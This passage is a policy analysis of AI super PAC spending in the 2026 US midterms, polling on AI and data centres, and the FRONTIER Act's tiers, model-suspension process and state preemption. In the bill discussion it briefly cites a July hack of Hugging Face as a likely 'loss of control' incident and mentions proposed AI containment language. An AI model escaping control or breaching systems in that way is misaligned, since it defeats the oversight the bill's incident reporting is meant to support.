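Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June effectively chose the winner. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, which was 42% of their spending on congressional primaries.

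Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but thought Congress should take the lead, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*. Its ads to Manhattan's Democrats instead linked Bores to immigration raids through his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores says he left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is a Leading the Future donor.

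This was typical of the network's advertising, which often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online ad campaigns. One ad praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Ads like these may help a candidate win, but such a win would not show what voters think of AI regulation.

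Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores, the sponsor of a frontier safety law, out of Congress, and other legislators may have noticed his defeat. Bores had warned that the spending would deter people from trying to regulate the industry. But his allies spent almost twice as much as his opponents and he still lost, so money probably didn't decide the race. Voters also can't have been rejecting AI safety, since they chose another candidate who supported it.

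Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier safety bills, won a House seat in San Francisco in November with Public First's support.

### The November results

Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and flipped more than 40 seats in the House. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. Even that would be 29 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

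Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, their most on any competitive race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

The table counts the general election candidates that Gage names as examples of each network's record. It leaves out Leading the Future's many winners in safe seats.

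| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Backed by Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Both networks | 5 of 5 | 1 of 8 |

A candidate's party predicts these results far better than which network backed them. In one Florida district, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. Public First has the better overall record mainly because it backed more Democrats in a very good year for Democrats.

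The two populist groups opposed ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. They could claim 11 defeats because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from the national swing.

### What a win rate can and can't tell us

Suppose a super PAC supports 80 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. Even if its ads have no effect, about 83 of the 90 should win, and the super PAC could advertise a success rate of roughly 93%.

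The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, Fairshake, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future, which borrowed much of its strategy from Fairshake, also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. In late October, Sledge calculated that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races.

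A super PAC can still gain influence by spending on a safe seat, even if the money doesn't change the result. A lawmaker who was always going to win may take a donor's call, or avoid a vote that would bring $8 million in attack ads at the next primary. Measuring that influence would require comparing lawmakers' votes on AI bills with who supported or threatened them, and the new Congress hasn't voted on any AI bills yet.

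That threat looks weaker than it did a year ago. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028.

Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication *Transformer*, thinks the pro-safety groups "won big" and that members of Congress will now be less afraid of the industry's super PACs. But he thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because members who believe that opposing the AI industry is safe may vote differently even if AI had no effect on who won. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI a bigger role and attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about it.

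### How much voters cared about AI

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that less than 0.5% of people in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote. But Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. The Times/Siena pollsters let people name any issue but only one, which understates concern about AI because it misses voters who cared about AI but cared slightly more about prices. NBC's pollsters named AI in their question, which probably overstates concern because it's easy to agree that something matters once a pollster mentions it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI also mattered indirectly, by affecting what people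 thought about the economy and corruption.

Polls about the pace of AI are much more consistent. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 (margin of error 2.9 percentage points), 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". The overall figure was 63% in February, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 71% in early May, according to YouGov (2026). In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys on general attitudes to AI and found more Americans negative than positive in every one.

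In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of respondents trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Safety against growth and China

People can think AI is moving too fast and still not want to give anything up to slow it down. So the most useful polls make people choose between slowing AI and keeping what they would have to give up.

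In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to developing AI, to manage potential risks to the country, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities of every group the pollsters reported favored caution. This is evidence against the idea that the argument about China wins elections. But "careful" sounds good to almost everyone, and the pollsters didn't say how much of its lead the US would lose by being careful. Support for caution might have been considerably lower if they had told people that China would overtake the United States.

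In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth that highly, as did about half for technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Competition with China, which Trump kept returning to, ranked lower among the public's priorities than among his. Because people could rate every goal as very important, the poll doesn't show that they would accept slower growth in exchange for safety.

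The public is also divided over who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28% wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% preferred state governments and 24% preferred Congress. Neither supporters of a single federal standard nor supporters of state laws can claim much of a mandate from voters.

### Electricity bills and the argument about growth

Opponents of regulation say that AI makes the country richer, but many voters judged the economy by their own bills and jobs. YouGov found that more Americans expected AI to hurt the economy than to help it, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 thought it would reduce the number of jobs.

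Data centers gave people something local to blame. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% said they would support a new data center in their area and 28% would oppose one. Support fell to 23% if the data center added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. The biggest concern was higher electricity costs for 29% of respondents, blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%.

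A data center can avoid raising its neighbors' electricity bills if the company pays for the new power lines and plants it needs. It can even lower those bills by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. But residents have to trust a utility and a regulator to arrange that, and they don't see the benefit to national GDP on their bills.

Democrat Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centers "pay their fair share" for electricity. In *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, GZERO Media expected others to copy her strategy. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races later ran ads against tech companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. Trump continued to argue for growth, saying that communities that rejected data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according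 to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Data centers do sometimes bring in large local tax revenue, but they employ few people once built.

On election day, voters decided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large operators that seek tax breaks.

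None of these votes was about frontier safety laws. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, claims more broadly in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed AI guardrails. The polls support this claim better than the election results do.

Opposition to data centers could still slow the industry considerably. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

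## The FRONTIER Act and rival federal safety bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent much of 2026 working on a federal safety law for frontier AI. Their June draft would have blocked a wide range of state laws for three years. The July version, the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked fewer laws but had no end date. On 19 November, 16 days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed letting states keep stricter rules.

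### The June draft

The first version was a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would have required frontier developers to disclose information about their models, get a form of outside audit and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have required them to report serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Other parts covered jobs, cybersecurity and research.

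In exchange, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the laws overridden would include state frontier safety laws, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content.

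This was a better offer than the 2025 moratorium, which came with no federal safety rules. Even so, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper reports, and industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it too, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One safety group told Roll Call that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

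The broad preemption probably made this worse. It gave a musician who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her songs a reason to oppose a law about catastrophic risk, a subject on which she may have no view. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

### What the July bill would require

Obernolte and Trahan introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

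| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, get a yearly audit, and register with the Commerce Department |
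| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator that reports at least every six months |

As written, the bill is stricter than any of the three state frontier laws. It would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas the states let developers decide what their frameworks contain. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises. The bill's licensed evaluators would also judge whether a very large developer's precautions were good enough. Most violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million for each day they continued.

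The bill also defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. California counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, while the bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model. It doesn't define "loss of control", but OpenAI's July hack of Hugging Face would probably qualify. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, calling the hack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

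The test that evaluators would apply is more lenient than it sounds. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $50 billion and it has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even though many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable.

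Much would also depend on officials who may not want to regulate AI companies. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly wants the government to stay out of the companies' way. Very large developers would not need an evaluator until a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the under secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin. This is a realistic worry, because the Commerce Department has already missed deadlines in Trump's own executive order on state AI laws.

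State attorneys general could partly make up for a passive federal government. Those who opted in would receive the reports and could sue for the federal penalties. But if the U.S. Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

### A legal process for stopping a model

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. Officials would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but they could skip this if the danger left too little time. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new written finding. Violating an order could cost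 $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would have to describe the problem and say what would get the order lifted. Anthropic says they didn't do this when they banned two of its models in June. Trahan told colleagues in September that the bill was an alternative to "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" federal governance, Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

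The process would protect companies less than it seems to. Courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A ban as long as the 19 days Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline could therefore end before a judge looked at it. Officials might also avoid the process by giving a different reason for a ban, such as keeping technology from a foreign government.

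### What section 9(b) would take from the states

Section 9(b) says no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, outside auditing of that work, and incident reporting. A savings clause lists what states could still do:

- enforce general laws that don't target AI developers
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as this puts no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models
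- protect children from harm caused by AI
- set rules for state governments' own use of AI

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It is much narrower than the June version. California's law on training data should survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk, and Colorado's law on automated decisions should survive too. Whistleblower protection is also outside the three areas, so California and Illinois could probably keep theirs.

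The sponsors dropped the June draft's federal protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that an employee could report an incident confidentially to the under secretary but would have no federal protection against being fired for it. The post calls the whistleblower section the best part of the June draft and recommends restoring it.

The word "new" could cause a lawsuit. California could argue that the duties it imposes aren't new, since they took effect in January 2026. The sponsors clearly meant to override them, and "enforce" suggests that existing laws are covered, but a summary from a congressional office isn't part of the statute. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the laws it wants to displace.

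The bill also leaves a gap because it blocks state requirements for some companies that its own duties don't cover. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spends $200 million a year on AI development would count as large in all three states, but not under the bill, because it spends only $600 million over three years. It would have no federal duty to publish a safety framework, and no state could impose one. Section 9(b) also protects developers of smaller models, even though the bill's own duties start at 10^26 operations. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper training methods made smaller models dangerous, only Congress could close the gap.

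The clause doesn't clearly stop states from banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, even though developers feared that most. Such a ban, like the one in SB 1047, isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Developers would argue that it conflicted with the federal test for acceptable risk, and they might win, since the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the Honda airbag case.

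Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the preemption would start immediately and never expire, while a market for licensed evaluators could be years away. The timing is a problem. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the states would lose their rules that day, but the Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a way to report incidents. Developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish federal safety frameworks and hire auditors.

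The bill won over some skeptics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes the auditing of AI companies, had concerns about the June draft but praised the July bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", Capitol Releases reports. Another endorsement in the same release asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That would prevent a gap in coverage during the transition, but it would not close the gap for companies below the thresholds.

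### The November revisions

The House referred the bill to two committees, where it was still pending in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored it, wanted the Energy and Commerce Committee to amend and vote on it that month. After the Hugging Face hack, he also wanted to add language on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House had still not voted on the bill when the election changed what its Democratic sponsors could hope to achieve.

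On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces the ban in section 9(b) with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Targeted News Service reports that her office said the text would follow.

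Her revisions also include assigned evaluators, corrective orders and a new office in the Commerce Department. The first two address weaknesses in the July text, under which a very large developer would choose and hire its own evaluator. That evaluator would have some reason to be lenient to keep the client, whereas an assigned one has less to lose by being strict. The July bill also lets evaluators recommend fixes but doesn't directly require developers to make them, and officials could step in only once a catastrophe was imminent. A corrective order could let them act earlier and without taking a model away from its users.

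### One incident under a ceiling and a floor

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI development, which makes it large but not very large under the July bill. In 2028, a thief copies the weights of one of its models and uses them in an attack that injures several people. Under state law, the developer has 15 days to report the incident to California and 72 hours to report it to New York and Illinois. Illinois also requires the developer to hire an auditor every year.

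The table shows what would happen to each rule. The last column assumes that Trahan's revised bill keeps the July deadlines and audits.

| State rule | July bill (ceiling) | November revision (floor) |
|---|---|---|
| California: report within 15 days | Replaced by a federal 72-hour deadline | Replaced by a federal 72-hour deadline |
| New York: report within 72 hours | Replaced by the same deadline for a federal report | Equal to the federal rule, so it may or may not survive |
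| Illinois: yearly audit | Replaced by a yearly federal audit | Survives if it is stricter than the federal audit |
| A future New York law requiring reports within 24 hours | Barred | Allowed |
| A future Illinois law requiring state-approved auditors | Barred | Probably allowed |

Either way, the developer would report this incident within 72 hours and hire an auditor once a year. Under the ceiling, it would send one report to the Commerce Department instead of three to the states, a small saving. A late report could cost the developer more under the July bill. If it reported the theft on the 13th day, it would meet California's deadline but could owe New York and Illinois up to $2 million combined for a first violation. Under the July bill, it would be 10 days late and could owe $10 million.

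A federal ceiling would mainly protect companies from laws that states haven't passed yet. That could be valuable, because companies can't plan for laws that don't exist. But the possibility of future state laws also gives safety advocates a reason to want a floor, which would let a state respond without waiting for 60 senators to agree if AI turns out to be more dangerous than Congress expected.

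A federal floor would also solve the timing problem. If Commerce officials were late with a federal rule, the state's rule should stay in force until then, because there would be no federal rule to compare it with.

### Who decides which rule is more protective

A 72-hour reporting deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. But if California kept its 15-day deadline and also required developers to report near misses that the federal law didn't cover, people could reasonably disagree about which law protected the public more.

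Congress could tell courts to compare state and federal laws one provision at a time. California would then lose its deadline but keep its broader list of incidents. If courts had to compare whole laws, a state could lose a strong provision because the same law contained a weak one. The federal medical privacy rules, which leave stricter state privacy laws in force, roughly follow the provision-by-provision approach.

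If Congress doesn't say who decides whether a state rule meets the federal floor, a company that thinks the rule is too weak can refuse to comply and argue the point in court. That could take years, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree. An agency could decide faster, but then the floor would depend on who ran the agency.

Federal law lets the Transportation Department review state rules on commercial vehicle safety. In 2018, during Trump's first term, federal officials found that California's meal and rest break rules for truckers were stricter than the federal rules but overrode them anyway, because the statute also let them consider safety benefits and the burden on commerce. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2021. If Trahan's bill gave the Commerce Department a similar power, an administration that disliked state AI laws could turn the federal minimum into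 something close to a maximum. Leaving these decisions to the courts seems safer, despite the delays.

### The $600 billion estimate

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

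Those assumptions must include large economic gains. Federal taxes come to about 17% of GDP, so $561 billion in extra revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output over ten years. That averages about 1% of current GDP a year, more than twice what the four biggest technology companies' extra capital spending adds in 2026.

The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, while the July bill targets only three. Even if Wagener is right, displacing three similar laws that apply to a handful of companies could account for very little of the $600 billion, and the bill would impose heavier duties on those companies in return. That may be why CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

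### Rival bills

A rival bill from Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This is closer to the Food and Drug Administration's approach to drugs than anything in the FRONTIER Act, so the argument about losing the lead over China is strongest against this bill. But government scientists would not be under pressure to please a client.

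Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, has a bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The full name behind the acronym includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so she evidently hopes to offer the president a national standard. But a duty of care can be harder on a company than a duty to publish, because nobody knows exactly what it requires until a court decides.

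Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025 would instead let companies ask the White House science office to waive federal regulations for two years at a time while they test AI products. It contains no general safety duties for frontier developers, so it gives Democrats little reason to accept limits on state laws.

In the House, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy have outlined a separate SAFE AI Act. Some Republicans in both chambers are therefore willing to publicly support AI safety legislation, though often not the same proposals.

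### The votes in 2027

H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but Democrats will then chair the committees. That makes it easier to get floor preemption, which lets states adopt stricter rules, through the House. A ceiling on state rules becomes harder to pass, since the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed even a three-year ceiling.

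A bill that every Democrat supports will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto will take 11 Republican senators and at least 29 House Republicans. The July bill had three House Republican sponsors, who backed a version with a ceiling. Some Republicans who privately want safety rules might be reluctant to vote against Trump on an issue he has made personal. An override looks very unlikely unless a serious accident changes Republicans' minds.

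Trump would be more likely to sign a ceiling bill, but Democrats control what reaches a vote, and 41 of them could block it in the Senate. A new law therefore needs the support of many Democrats and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to help override his veto.

### Is preemption the price of Trump's signature?

Trump wants a single federal standard. Since the midterms he has said he doesn't mind guardrails but has also spoken against regulation, and none of this commits him to signing or vetoing a particular bill. But Trahan's proposed floor would create federal duties and leave stricter state ones in place, and Trump has spent two years opposing both.

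The FRONTIER Act would also limit the president's power by requiring officials to follow a set procedure before stopping a dangerous model. In September he boasted of having stopped Anthropic without such a procedure. He might veto the bill over that requirement even if the sponsors gave him everything he wanted on state laws.

The prospect of a veto has affected how members talk about the bill. In July, Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but said Congress needed a bill that could pass and "get signed into law", according to Jay Obernolte's office. The July savings clauses for child safety and for state governments' own use of AI match two of the exceptions in Trump's December 2025 order. The sponsors may have written them with Trump in mind, although the fight over the moratorium had also shown that Republicans would insist on protecting child safety laws.

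The veto doesn't explain the timing of the switch to a floor, though, because Trump had the same veto power before the election. Control of Congress changed in November, which suggests that the ceiling was at least partly a concession to win Republican votes and a place on the House schedule, rather than only to get Trump's signature. Trahan may also have started with a position she expects to trade away. Or Democrats may be content to send Trump a popular bill and let him veto it before the 2028 election.

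If the two sides bargain, they have several options between barring all stricter state rules and setting only a federal minimum. Congress could let a state rule lapse only once an equally strict federal rule was working. It could preempt state laws only for companies that the federal law covers. It could bring back the June draft's three-year limit on preemption, so that states would regain their powers if federal officials did a poor job. Democrats could accept some of these options without giving up much, and Trump could still say he had ended the patchwork of state laws for the leading companies.

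Neither the industry nor safety advocates urgently need a deal, but both have reasons to want one. Without a deal, California, New York and Illinois keep their laws, and other states can copy them. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the trade group CCIA asked him to veto it. The spread of state laws gives the industry a growing reason to accept federal rules in return for some preemption. Safety advocates would also lose something without a deal, because no state law lets officials suspend a dangerous model or requires licensed evaluators to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate.

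Congress could also put AI rules in a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, as supporters of preemption tried to do with the defense bill in 2025. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode him within days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Those members were voting mainly for military pay and equipment. For Congress to override a veto again, many of them would have to support the defense bill just as strongly with a contested AI law in it, and Senate Republicans would have the votes to keep the AI law out.
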